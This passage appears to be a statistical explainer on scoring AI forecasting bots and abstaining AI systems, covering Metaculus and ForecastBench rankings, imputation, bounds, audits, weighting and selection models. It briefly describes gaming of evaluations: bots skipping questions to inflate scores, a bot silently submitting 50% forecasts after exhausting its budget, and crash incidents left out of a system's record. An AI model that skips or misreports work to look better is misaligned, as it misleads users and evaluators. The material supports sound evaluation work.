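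A forecaster gains by skipping questions on which it expects a negative score. Suppose a bot expects to score +15 on each of 200 questions and −10 on each of another 97. If it answers everything, its expected sum is 2,030. If it skips the 97, its expected sum is 3,000. Because the prize formula squares the sum, skipping more than doubles the bot's weight. Its expected average per answered question also rises from 6.8 to 15, even though its forecasts are no better.

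Forecasters who trust their own probabilities more than everybody else's will never expect a negative Peer score. But they can still score below zero on average when others have information they can't see. Suppose a bot has no idea about an event and says 50%, while its rivals give 90% to one outcome and are right nine times in ten. The bot's expected Peer score is about −37. Tournaments often hide the crowd's forecast at first so that the bot can't copy it, but the bot's maker could still learn from past results which topics to avoid.

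Metaculus describes its tournament scoring as essentially proper when there are many independent questions. A proper score gives forecasters a reason to state the probabilities they believe, but being proper doesn't prevent selective abstention, so an honest forecaster can still choose which questions to answer under the Peer score. The sum of an entrant's scores is a reasonable measure of performance on all the questions only if the entrant answered nearly all of them.

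### Sums, averages and the number of entrants beaten

Ranking forecasters by total score can give a very different order from ranking them by average score. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for bots had 297 scored questions and used spot Peer scores, which count only the forecast standing at one set moment. The table shows six of the top eight bots. Dividing each bot's total score by its average gives the number of questions it answered.

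| Bot | Rank by sum | Questions answered | Average Peer score | Sum | Sum divided by 297 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreeneiBot2 | 1 | 288 | 18.9 | 5,442 | 18.3 |
| Preseen-Atlas | 2 | 290 | 18.3 | 5,293 | 17.8 |
| SynapseSeer | 3 | 296 | 16.9 | 4,993 | 16.8 |
| manticAI | 4 | 293 | 16.0 | 4,690 | 15.8 |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 5 | 228 | 18.3 | 4,162 | 14.0 |
| CumulativeBot | 8 | 246 | 16.0 | 3,942 | 13.3 |

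The last column equals the average multiplied by n/N, where n is the number of questions the bot answered and N is the number in the tournament. Ranking by the sum is therefore the same as ranking by the average scaled by participation. Preseen-Chestnut narrowly had the second-highest average of these bots, but it skipped 69 questions and came fifth.

Ranking by the sum hurt two other bots much more. futuresearch answered 51 questions and came 41st, and winstonBot answered 137 and came 21st, although both had averages that would have put them in the top five. Metaculus says they may just have been lucky, which is partly why it ranks by the sum. Luck is plausible with so few questions. The 95% interval around GreeneiBot2's average extends about 3.7 points either way, but with equally variable scores on 51 questions it would extend nearly 9, enough to cover the gap between first place and a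 rank well below tenth.

But the sum doesn't separate luck from low participation, so it would push futuresearch down even if the bot were truly the best. The average, with its interval, is better for judging how good a bot's forecasts are, and the sum is better for judging how much useful forecasting it did. Another option is to require a minimum number of questions. *What AI forecasting strategy works best spring 2026 survey* calculates its correlations only from bots with at least 100 scored questions, so that a few lucky forecasts can't swing the results.

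Low participation among rivals can also make a bot look better than it is. Metaculus entered a simple bot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its Summer 2025 Cup, which was mainly for humans. The bot came 37th of 551 entrants, ahead of 93% of them. But only 51 entrants forecast on more than 75% of the questions, and the bot also came 37th among those, ahead of 27%. Every entrant who beat it was in that group, while most of the other 500 had made too few forecasts to build up a high total score.

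The pattern was stronger in spring 2026, when a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants and 33rd of the 54 with high participation. It was therefore in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of those with high participation. Neither ranking shows how the occasional entrants would have done on the questions they skipped. Metaculus' *Q1 AI benchmarking results human pros crush bots* similarly warns that an earlier bot's rank of 25th of 617 doesn't necessarily mean that it forecasts better than 95% of the participants.

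### ForecastBench's difficulty-adjusted Brier score

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), tests AI systems on 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The benchmark originally ranked forecasters by their plain Brier scores, but Bastani and colleagues say this stopped working once forecasters were answering different questions.

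Their replacement subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. Write b for a forecaster's Brier score on a question, γ for the question's difficulty and γ̄ for the average difficulty over a reference set of questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula as

adjusted score = b − γ + γ̄.

The benchmark averages this over the forecaster's questions. Adding γ̄ back doesn't affect the ranking, but it keeps the scores on a familiar scale, where always saying 50% gives 0.25.

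For market questions, the difficulty is the market's squared error, γ = (m − o)², where m is the market price as a probability and o is the outcome. If the market also correctly prices the questions answered by the two perfect forecasters from the start of the section, at 5% and 40%, its expected errors are 0.0475 and 0.24, and both forecasters get the same expected adjusted score, γ̄.

Subtracting the market's Brier score from each forecaster's can reverse their ranking. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% to an event that the market prices at 4%, another gives 50% to a different event that the market prices at 60%, and neither event happens. Their plain Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25. Subtracting the market's scores of 0.0016 and 0.36 leaves +0.0084 and −0.11. The first forecaster did slightly worse than the market, and the second beat it despite a much worse plain score.

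Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model:

bᵢⱼ = αᵢ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here bᵢⱼ is forecaster i's Brier score on question j, αᵢ is how much error that forecaster tends to make, γⱼ is how hard the question is for everybody, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. The usual way to fit such a model is to choose the α and γ values that minimize the sum of the squared εᵢⱼ. An invented example with average scores on two sets of questions shows how the model can link forecasters who never answered the same question.

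| Forecaster | Plain score, 2024 questions | Plain score, 2025 questions | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | none | 0.08 |
| Old model | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| New model | none | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The new model has a better plain score than the superforecasters. But the old model, which answered both sets, did 0.04 better on the 2025 questions, which suggests that they were easier. With the old model as the reference point (α = 0), the difficulty is 0.15 for the superforecasters' questions and 0.11 for the 2025 questions, an average of 0.13. The superforecasters' adjusted score is then 0.10 − 0.15 + 0.13 = 0.08, which is 0.02 better than the new model's adjusted score of 0.08 − 0.11 + 0.13 = 0.10.

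This assumes that the old model was equally skilled in both years. If outdated knowledge had added 0.02 to its 2025 score, the 2025 questions would be even easier than they seemed, and the superforecasters' true lead would be 0.04. Using an aging model to link the two years therefore makes newer models look better than they are. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, the benchmark stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past the end of its training data. That limits the problem, though a model can lose some accuracy within a year.

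FRI tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports the results as rank correlations, where 1 means a score ranks the forecasters in exactly the right order.

| Score | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

The Brier skill score compares a forecaster's score with that of a reference forecast. The plain Brier score's weak result is the clearest reason not to use it when question sets differ. The adjusted score's lead over the Peer score is less certain to carry over to real forecasts, because it depends on how FRI set the difficulty of the simulated questions.

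According to Dominus, ForecastBench also requires a model to forecast at least 95% of the questions to appear on its leaderboard, and it fills in the rest with forecasts of 50%. Skipping even 5% can affect a comparison. If a model scores 0.10 on the questions it answers and skips 5% of questions of ordinary difficulty, the filled-in forecasts raise its score by 0.0075, to 0.1075. For comparison, the gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems was 0.017 in March 2026.

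### Why an old forecast's score can change

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published its results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A higher index is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. The index was first described as strictly proper. Readers pointed out that this was an error, because on a single question a forecaster can raise the expected index by exaggerating to 0% or 100%. Over the hundreds of questions on ForecastBench, the incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears.

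A bigger problem for readers is that the adjusted index moves when the question pool changes. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to γ̄, which rose by 37% to 0.077. The index is calculated from the sum of γ̄ and the difference between the superforecasters' Brier score and the market's. That difference stayed at −0.0173 (0.0830 minus 0.1003) on the 57 market questions that had resolved.

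A reader therefore has to compare scores from the same day. In August, a system from Cassi AI had an index of 76.6 on market questions, one point above the superforecasters. It would seem almost four points behind if compared with the superforecasters' April figure. The difference from the market, −0.0173, would be a better number to publish because it doesn't shift in this way.

The index is also hard to interpret without knowing what information each forecaster had. The tournament gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus calculated that a program that submitted the price it was shown would have an index of 70.9. FRI's own test models reached only 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Even when forecasters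 answer the same questions, no adjustment for question difficulty corrects for differences in the information they were given.

### Objections to the comparison with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the institute compares improving AI systems with forecasts that people made once, in July 2024. Those people worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives.

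Good Judgment is right that the result is weak evidence of what superforecasters could do in 2026 with their usual methods. The lack of updating is less unfair than it sounds, since an AI system also submits only one forecast on each market question. The complaint about teamwork is stronger because AI entrants may combine several models. Good Judgment's earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, says that about eight people forecast each question, while even the company's basic commercial jobs usually have at least 16. It also says that developers can now study the types of dataset questions in advance, which the superforecasters couldn't do in 2024. A difficulty adjustment would not remove that advantage if the older models used as links had not benefited from the same preparation.

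The article also objects to the lack of shared questions. Bastani and colleagues had already acknowledged that GPT-4.5's position relative to superforecasters was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models" on dataset questions. On market questions, the comparison links forecasters through the market price, so it assumes that markets were about as accurate in 2026 as in 2024. If markets have improved, perhaps because AI systems now trade on them, newer entrants face a harder standard and the comparison understates their progress.

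FRI concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and that the results fit parity better than a clear AI lead. It announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. New forecasts on current questions would make the long chain of older models unnecessary, although Good Judgment argues that another round with the same design would only postpone the problem. Metaculus avoids extrapolation by having human professionals and bots answer some of the same questions (99 in spring 2026).

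Dominus examined whether the adjustment cancels out the effect of choosing questions. Subtracting the market's whole error is fair only if a forecaster's advantage or disadvantage against the market is the same on easy and hard questions. It is not the same, because when the market's error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two-thirds of a unit. This is unsurprising, since a forecaster who is less confident than the market has a smaller error when the market is badly wrong. But forecasters can't choose questions by the market's error, which is unknown until the outcome.

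But forecasters can see the market price in advance, so Dominus also sorted 423,396 forecasts by how close the price was to 50%. The average forecaster did best against the market when the price was closest to 50%. The average forecaster's score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain groups of questions, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. An entrant who answered mainly uncertain questions could therefore score much better against the market without being more skilled.

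The superforecasters' mix of questions did not help them. Correcting for it changes their lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. Strong forecasters' results vary less with the price, with a spread of 0.013 instead of 0.035. The superforecasters also had more questions in the middle of the range and fewer near certainty, and the effects nearly canceled out. The small number of questions, only 57, creates much more doubt about the lead, which has a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Those questions count for half of the superforecasters' overall score, as much as their 521 dataset questions.

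A richer model could relax the assumption that a hard question adds the same amount to every forecaster's error. *An IRT forecasting model* uses item response theory from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who took different tests. The model estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates strong forecasters from weak ones. The second quantity is hard to estimate well when few forecasters answered the question.

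### What to put in place of a missing forecast

An evaluator who wants one score over all the questions has to fill in a value for each one a forecaster skipped, which statisticians call imputation. The rule for choosing that value affects which questions a forecaster would want to skip. The table shows the expected Brier score each rule gives for a skipped question.

| Forecast used | Event with a true probability of 5% | Event with a true probability of 40% |
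|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated forecast, for comparison | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A well-calibrated crowd's forecast | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| The forecaster's last forecast, if it was 20% | 0.07 | 0.28 |

Filling with 50% penalizes a good forecaster heavily for skipping an easy question but hardly at all for skipping a hard one. A forecaster who would have said 70% on the 40% question expects a score of 0.33, so skipping it and receiving 0.25 is an improvement. The rule is still suitable if a user with no forecast would be left guessing, and it is simple to check.

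The crowd's forecast is a better substitute for a skipped forecast when the user could look it up for free. It adjusts to each question's difficulty, and a forecaster who would have beaten the crowd loses that advantage by skipping. But it credits a weak forecaster with the crowd's accuracy on every question they skip. A Peer score of zero has a similar effect, since it treats the absent forecaster as average. Somebody who skipped everything would tie with the crowd, so the evaluator needs to report participation alongside the score or require a minimum level of participation.

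Carrying forward the last forecast makes sense if the user would have continued to rely on it, but that forecast can be badly out of date. A forecaster might reasonably give a 20% chance in June that a government will fall by the end of the year, and 2% on December 20 if nothing has happened. If the government survives, the old forecast scores 0.04 for the last days of the year instead of 0.0004. That penalty is fair for a service that promised daily updates, but not for one that promised a single forecast in June. The rule also can't fill in questions the forecaster never answered, because there is no earlier forecast to carry forward.

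Tournaments often combine these rules. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, scored forecasters from a large US government tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. After someone's first forecast on a question, their latest forecast counted every day. For the days before that, they received the median score of those who had already forecast. Karvetski and colleagues then calculated how many standard deviations each person's score was from the average on the same question. They left out questions that a person never answered, so the method corrects for difficulty and late starts but doesn't penalize skipping.

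Harsher penalties discourage skipping more strongly. scoringutils can fill a gap with the worst score that any model received on that question, though one very bad forecast by a rival can then determine the penalty. *Evaluation intraday*, the rules of the live forecasting platform Predico, sets an intermediate penalty. Predico first tries to fill gaps with earlier forecasts. If any required slot is still empty, the forecaster's whole day gets the 75th percentile of the other forecasters' scores, which is worse than most of them received. A forecaster who expects to do even worse that day would still gain by not submitting, although missed days also count against eligibility for the monthly league.

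Some evaluators scale a score by participation instead of filling gaps. For accuracy, multiplying by n/N is the same as counting every skipped question as wrong. For a Brier score it goes badly wrong, because lower is better. A forecaster who answers 80 of 100 questions and scores 0.12 would "improve" to 0.096, and one who answered nothing would get a perfect zero. The evaluator should scale the improvement over a reference score instead:

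scaled improvement = (0.25 − Brier score) × n/N.

In this example, the scaled score is 0.13 × 0.8, or 0.104. That corresponds to a Brier score of 0.146, which the forecaster would also get if the evaluator assigned a 50% forecast to each of the 20 skipped questions. Scaling by participation is therefore a form of imputation, and it has the same weakness that forecasters lose little by skipping hard questions.

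How an evaluator handles missing forecasts should depend on why they are missing. scoringutils distinguishes a model that was meant to forecast only deaths, not cases, from one that missed a deadline. In the first situation, it is fairer to compare all models on deaths alone. In the second, the evaluator should fill in the missing score, because a user would have been left without a forecast. scoringutils suggests a baseline model's score as a reasonable default where a suitable baseline exists, but says more research is needed on how to choose one.

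Missing forecasts can also be mistaken for real ones. One developer quoted in *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* added an expensive model to a bot, and the bot used up its daily budget after about four questions. It then submitted 50% on every later question without any warning. A count of submissions would show full participation, and the bot's average score would mix real forecasts with failures. An evaluator can look for long runs of forecasts at exactly 50% and ask the operator for the logs.

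## Estimating the results that are missing

Filling in a missing result with a fixed value, such as a forecast of 50%, produces a usable score but doesn't show how the system would have done on the tasks it skipped. Several statistical methods can estimate that, and they differ mainly in how much the evaluator has to assume.

Take the record from the start, with 1,000 eligible tasks, coverage c of 70% and an error rate r of 8% on the answered tasks. If q is the accuracy the system had, or would have had, on the missing ones, the identity behind the overstatement formula becomes

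overall accuracy = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)q.

The record supplies the first term, which is 0.70 × 0.92 = 0.644. Only q is unknown.

### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about the missing tasks, q could be anything from 0 to 1. Overall accuracy therefore lies between 64.4%, if every missing task failed, and 94.4%, if every one succeeded. The economist Charles Manski is the best-known advocate of such bounds. His *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) starts from the point that "data alone do not suffice" for conclusions about a population, so an analyst should first work out what the data imply without extra assumptions.

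The gap between the two bounds always equals the share of tasks that are missing. *Partial Identification*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with houses that never go on the market. At one extreme none of them would have sold, and at the other all of them would have. Collecting more data doesn't narrow the gap if the same share is missing, so 700 answers to 1,000 tasks and 70,000 answers to 100,000 tasks both leave a 30-point range.

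The bounds are most useful when few results are missing. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) tests image recognition on 500 pictures. One of GPT's responses was lost to a technical failure, so the paper reports GPT's accuracy as 51.4–51.6%. It counts only technical failures as missing and marks replies in an invalid format wrong under both bounds, so such replies can't raise a model's score.

Bounds also work for the Brier score, because the score on any question lies between 0 and 1. A forecaster that answers 70% of the questions and averages 0.10 on them has an overall score between 0.07 and 0.37.

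The range narrows if we assume that the system would have done no better on the tasks it declined than on those it answered. The upper bound then falls from 94.4% to 92%. This assumption is reasonable for a system that declines when its confidence is low, but less so for one with a safety filter, which may block easy questions because of their subject.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) narrows the range further by having a language model rate every case, including those with no result. The ratings can be inaccurate, but among cases with the same true result, they must not depend on whether that result is missing. In a partly simulated customer-service experiment, even simple ratings made the intervals about 89% narrower on average. The condition is doubtful for abstentions because signs of difficulty that lead a system to abstain may also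 affect the language model's rating, whatever the result would have been.

### A random audit of declined tasks

An evaluator who can run the system can measure q directly. They draw a random sample of the declined tasks, make the system attempt them, and grade the results. Suppose they draw 60 of the 300 and the system gets 30 right. The estimate of q is 50%, and overall accuracy is 0.644 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 79.4%. With n audited tasks, the 95% margin of error is

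1.96 × (1 − c) × √(q(1 − q)/n) = 1.96 × 0.30 × √(0.25/60) = 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points either way.

The audit needs few tasks because its sampling error affects only the missing 30%. If the evaluator had ignored the recorded results and graded 60 tasks drawn from all 1,000, the margin of error would have been about 10 points. Even an audit of ten tasks would give a margin of about 9 points, whereas the worst-case range extends 15 points either side of its midpoint.

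The margin of 3.8 points is slightly wider than necessary for these 1,000 tasks, because the audit covered a fifth of the declined ones. Correcting for this reduces it to 3.4 points. For predicting performance on future tasks from the same source, the margin is about 4.2 points, because the 700 answered tasks are then a sample too.

The evaluator must choose which declined tasks to sample, since an operator could pick easy ones. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) proposes that regulators make vendors reveal the hidden predictions for an agreed share of the cases their systems decline. The paper cites a US investigation that found 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver just before a crash. If an operator leaves such crashes out of the system's record, the published figures will make the system look safer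 than it is.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) audited every abstention by requiring a best guess for each question a model had declined. The questions came from PopQA, a factual question set that includes many obscure ones. One prompt simply allowed models to answer "I don't know". The researchers' own prompt, I-CALM, also asked for a confidence score, stated a reward for abstaining and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their published rates.

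| Model and prompt | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy of forced guesses | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy with a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" | 29% | 78% | 36% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 65% | 20% | 45% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" | 70% | 68% | 31% | 57% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 68% | 22% | 54% | 56% |
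| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 49% | 9% | 27% | 31% |

In the first row, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the questions it answered is 30 points higher than its accuracy on all questions. It would also have got some of the questions it declined right, so counting every abstention as an error would have put its accuracy at 23%, less than half the audited figure.

### Whether a forced answer shows what the system would have done

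An audit is useful only if the forced answers resemble those the system would have given without the option to decline. The last two columns of the table show overall accuracy with forced guesses and accuracy with a plain prompt. The two are within about two points of each other for GPT-5 mini and Gemini, but for Llama, accuracy with forced guesses is nearly four points lower. Forced guesses are therefore a good but imperfect substitute on short factual questions.

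An abstention can have little to do with uncertainty. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true-or-false logic problems and then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average. When the researchers replaced it with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean", the models chose that word almost as often.

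When Ling and colleagues removed the option to decline and reran the problems the models had declined, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model would score 66% if it could solve about a third of the problems and guessed the rest. Evaluators should therefore subtract lucky guesses when estimating how many problems a system can solve, but not when estimating how often its answers would have been right.

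The wording of the prompt that forces an answer can also change the answer. Moon compared the questions that small open models declined with those they would have declined if they had followed their own estimates of whether they knew the answer. Judged by the forced answers, the models withheld about 6 fewer right answers per 100 abstentions than they would have by following those estimates. But some answers changed between prompts, and when Moon adjusted for this in two ways, the models withheld 8 more by one method and 2 more by the other. Evaluators shouldn't choose between two systems based on differences this small. They should write the forcing prompt in advance, keep it close to the normal one, and repeat part of the audit with different wording.

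Forcing an agent to act can do damage, for example if the task is to delete files or move money. The evaluator can instead run the agent in a copy of the environment, or have it write out the action, without taking it, for an expert to judge. If the agent declined a request because fulfilling it would be harmful, a forced attempt has no value, and the evaluator should grade the refusal as correct under a rule written in advance.

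Evaluators can't safely force the system to attempt every task it declined, but they can apply worst-case bounds to only the tasks that remain. Suppose 50 of the 300 declined tasks are unsafe to force, and the system gets half of an audited sample of the other 250 right. Overall accuracy is then between 76.9% and 81.9%, plus or minus about 3 points for sampling error. If the system itself is no longer available, evaluators can't audit it. Investment researchers face this problem when a stock is delisted and nobody records its final return.

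### Weighting the answered tasks

When an audit is impossible, an evaluator can use the answered tasks to stand in for similar ones that the system declined, as in the earlier example of legal tasks that counted double because the operator had published only half of them. This is inverse probability weighting. The estimate is

(1/N) × the sum of sᵢ/eᵢ over all answered tasks,

where N is the number of eligible tasks, sᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and eᵢ is the chance that the system would answer a task like i.

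Suppose the 1,000 tasks in the running example consist of 500 easy and 500 hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 500 | 500 |
| Answered | 450 | 250 |
| Right | 441 | 203 |
| Chance of an answer | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weight per answer | 1.11 | 2 |
| Estimated right, had it answered all | 490 | 406 |

The weighted estimate is (490 + 406)/1,000, or 89.6%. This is lower than the published 92% because the system skipped more of the hard tasks, but it is still about 10 points above the audit's 79.4%. The weights imply that the system would have got 84% of the declined tasks right, whereas it got only 30 of 60 right in the audit. Within each group, the system must have declined the tasks it was most likely to fail. The evaluator's two labels don't capture that difference, so weights based on them can't correct for it.

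*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), on models that predict whether candidate drugs are safe, sets out the conditions for weighting to work. The analyst must know or be able to estimate the chance of seeing each result. The results must be missing at random, given the features the analyst can see. The chance of seeing a result must also be above zero for every kind of case. If the system never answers some kind of task, no answered task can represent that kind, and the analyst needs evidence from outside the record.

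Choe and colleagues apply these conditions to classifiers that abstain. They point out that a classifier has no access to the right answer to a fresh test question, so whether it abstains can depend only on the input and on chance. The missing results are therefore missing at random if the evaluator adjusts for the whole input. But to make that adjustment, the evaluator has to learn from limited data how the whole input affects both abstention and accuracy. Adjusting only for a label such as "hard" doesn't guarantee that the results are missing at random.

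The requirement that every input have some chance of being answered is harder to meet. A system with a fixed confidence threshold always declines the same inputs, and Choe and colleagues show that its accuracy on them could be anything. Language models are more likely to meet the requirement because they usually choose their words partly at random. *RAW* (2026), a method that uses chat logs to measure the effects of refusals, relies on groups of nearly identical prompts, some of which a model refused and some of which it answered. An evaluator could similarly ask each question ten times and give an answer a weight of five if the model answered in only two of the ten runs. But the model may have answered only when it happened to recall the right fact, and then the estimate would still be too high.

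In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) tested weighting on a language model in a setting where they also knew the true value. They gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to GLM-5.3, then changed one intermediate value in each and checked whether the model reached the correct new answer. It did so on 50.7% of all the problems and on 58.1% of those it had originally solved, which are the only ones some researchers include in tests of this kind.

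That left a gap of 7.4 points. To close it, Pan and Pan weighted the solved problems by the number of arithmetic steps that could be changed, a visible sign of difficulty. This removed only 23–34% of the gap, depending on how they estimated the weights. Most of the bias came from differences that the step count didn't capture. The problems were selected by correctness instead of abstention, but the arithmetic is the same.

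### Combining weights with predictions

Large weights make an estimate unstable. If the system answers 2% of some kind of task, each of those answers counts 50 times, and one lucky answer can move the total. A doubly robust estimate reduces this problem with a second model, which predicts accuracy from the features of a task. Write p̂ᵢ for the prediction on task i, and let aᵢ be 1 if the system answered and 0 if it declined. The estimate is the average over all eligible tasks of

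p̂ᵢ + (aᵢ/eᵢ)(sᵢ − p̂ᵢ).

The first term predicts the result of every task, answered or not. The second term corrects those predictions using their weighted errors on the answered tasks. The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right.

Choe and colleagues tested this in simulations with two classifiers. Classifier A's true accuracy was 86% and B's was 74%, but on the cases they answered they scored 86% and 81%, which reduced A's apparent lead from 12 points to 5. In 1,000 simulations, 95% intervals from the doubly robust method missed the true difference 5% of the time, the intended rate. Intervals from weighting alone were about twice as wide and missed it 3% or 14% of the time, depending on how the weights were estimated. When the researchers used simple linear models for both parts of the doubly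 robust method, neither part could fit the data, and the intervals missed the true difference every time.

Choe and colleagues also compared real image classifiers whose hidden predictions they could check. The method gave the correct verdict in all three comparisons, including one in which both classifiers used fixed thresholds. They say it worked in that case because the two classifiers declined similar images and would have done about equally well on them, but an evaluator can't count on either condition.

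These conditions must still hold when an AI model is used to predict the missing results. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) examines methods that combine many machine predictions with a smaller set of true results. In a test on house prices, the researchers made expensive houses more likely to have a recorded price. Every method then gave biased estimates, and the bias generally grew as this selection became stronger. Such methods are better suited to getting more from a random audit, where the evaluator sees a randomly chosen subset of the results.

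### Selection models

A selection model tries to correct for differences that the evaluator can't see. The standard version comes from Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, which applies it to the labor supply of women, whose wages appear in the data only if they have jobs. For a system that abstains, the model has two equations:

the system answers if z·γ + u > 0

its answer is right if x·β + v > 0.

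Here x stands for the visible features of the task, and z for those features plus at least one more variable. The coefficients γ and β measure the effects of these variables. The terms u and v stand for everything the evaluator can't see, and they may be correlated. A positive correlation means that the system tends to answer the tasks on which it does better than their visible features would suggest.

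For a numerical result such as a wage or a forecast error, Heckman's insight was that selection adds a term to the average result among the cases the analyst sees. If u and v follow a normal distribution and u has a standard deviation of 1, that average is

x·β + ρσ × φ(z·γ)/Φ(z·γ).

Here ρ is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of v, and φ and Φ are the height of the normal curve at a given point and the area under the curve to the left of that point. An ordinary regression omits the second term, and this omission is the "specification error" of the title. Heckman corrects it by estimating the first equation, calculating φ/Φ for each observed case and including that ratio in the regression.

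The extra variable in z must affect whether the system answers but not whether it is right. HIV surveys have a similar problem with missing results, because people who suspect they are infected may decline a test. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* takes the interviewer's identity as the extra variable. Some interviewers persuade more people to take the test, but which interviewer visits is plausibly unrelated to whether a person has HIV. If the infection rate among those tested differs between persuasive and unpersuasive interviewers, the difference gives information about those who refused.

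For an AI system, the best such variable is a confidence threshold that the operator changes at random. Suppose that a strict threshold gives 60% coverage and 94% accuracy, and a lenient one gives 80% coverage and 89% accuracy. The share of all tasks answered correctly rises from 56.4% to 71.2%, so the system got 74% of the additional tasks right. This calculation assumes only that the operator chose the threshold at random. The hardest fifth of tasks remains unanswered, and the selection model uses the normal curve to extend the pattern to them. This gives an estimated accuracy of about 44% on those tasks and about 80% overall.

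The final step depends heavily on the normal curve, without which overall accuracy could be anything from 71.2% to 91.2%. It is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If accuracy under the strict threshold had been 95% instead of 94%, the model's estimate would have fallen by two or three points. Prompting for caution would be a poor replacement for the threshold, because it can change the answers as well as the number of abstentions.

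*Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models* calls the use of these models in epidemiology controversial, partly because they are so rare there. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* notes that weighting, the alternative, is enough if results are missing at random, but that nobody can verify from the data whether they are. A selection model without a credible extra variable is worse than either weighting or a selection model that has one, because its correction comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

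### Tipping points

An evaluator often needs to know only whether a claim holds, not an exact estimate. A tipping-point analysis calculates how bad the missing results would have to be to overturn the claim. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes this as inverting the bounds, which means the analyst sets the result to the point where the conclusion changes and solves for the missing quantity.

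Suppose an operator says that its system beats a human baseline of B, where the humans attempted every task. The claim is true if q is above

q* = (B − c(1 − r))/(1 − c).

For the running example, with 64.4% of all tasks answered correctly, the tipping point depends on the baseline as follows.

| Human baseline | The system beats it if |
|---|---|
| 60% | always, even with every missing task wrong |
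| 75% | it got more than 35% of the missing tasks right |
| 85% | it got more than 69% of the missing tasks right |
| 95% | never, even with every missing task right |

Despite its published accuracy of 92%, the system does not beat the 85% baseline once the tasks it declined are counted, according to the audit's estimate. It would have needed to get more than two-thirds of those tasks right, and the audit's estimate is between about 37% and 63%. The system still beats 75%, though only narrowly at the low end of that range.

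When both systems have missing results, the evaluator has to vary the assumptions about each system's gaps. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* reports that the evoke trials used such a two-way analysis, with separate penalties for missing results in different groups. Suppose a rival answers 90% of the tasks with 84% accuracy, so it gets at least 75.6% of all tasks right. If the rival would have failed every task it declined, the system with 70% coverage would need to succeed on more than 37% of the tasks it declined to win. If the rival would have succeeded on every task it declined, that threshold rises to 71%.

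A lead can also stop being statistically significant well before it disappears. In a simulated medical example from *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, a treatment's benefit vanished if the missing patients in the treated group were 7.2 points worse than predicted, but it lost significance at about 4.7 points. Patients who responded differed from those who didn't by the equivalent of 4–6 points, so a 7.2-point shortfall was barely plausible, while a 4.7-point shortfall was quite likely.

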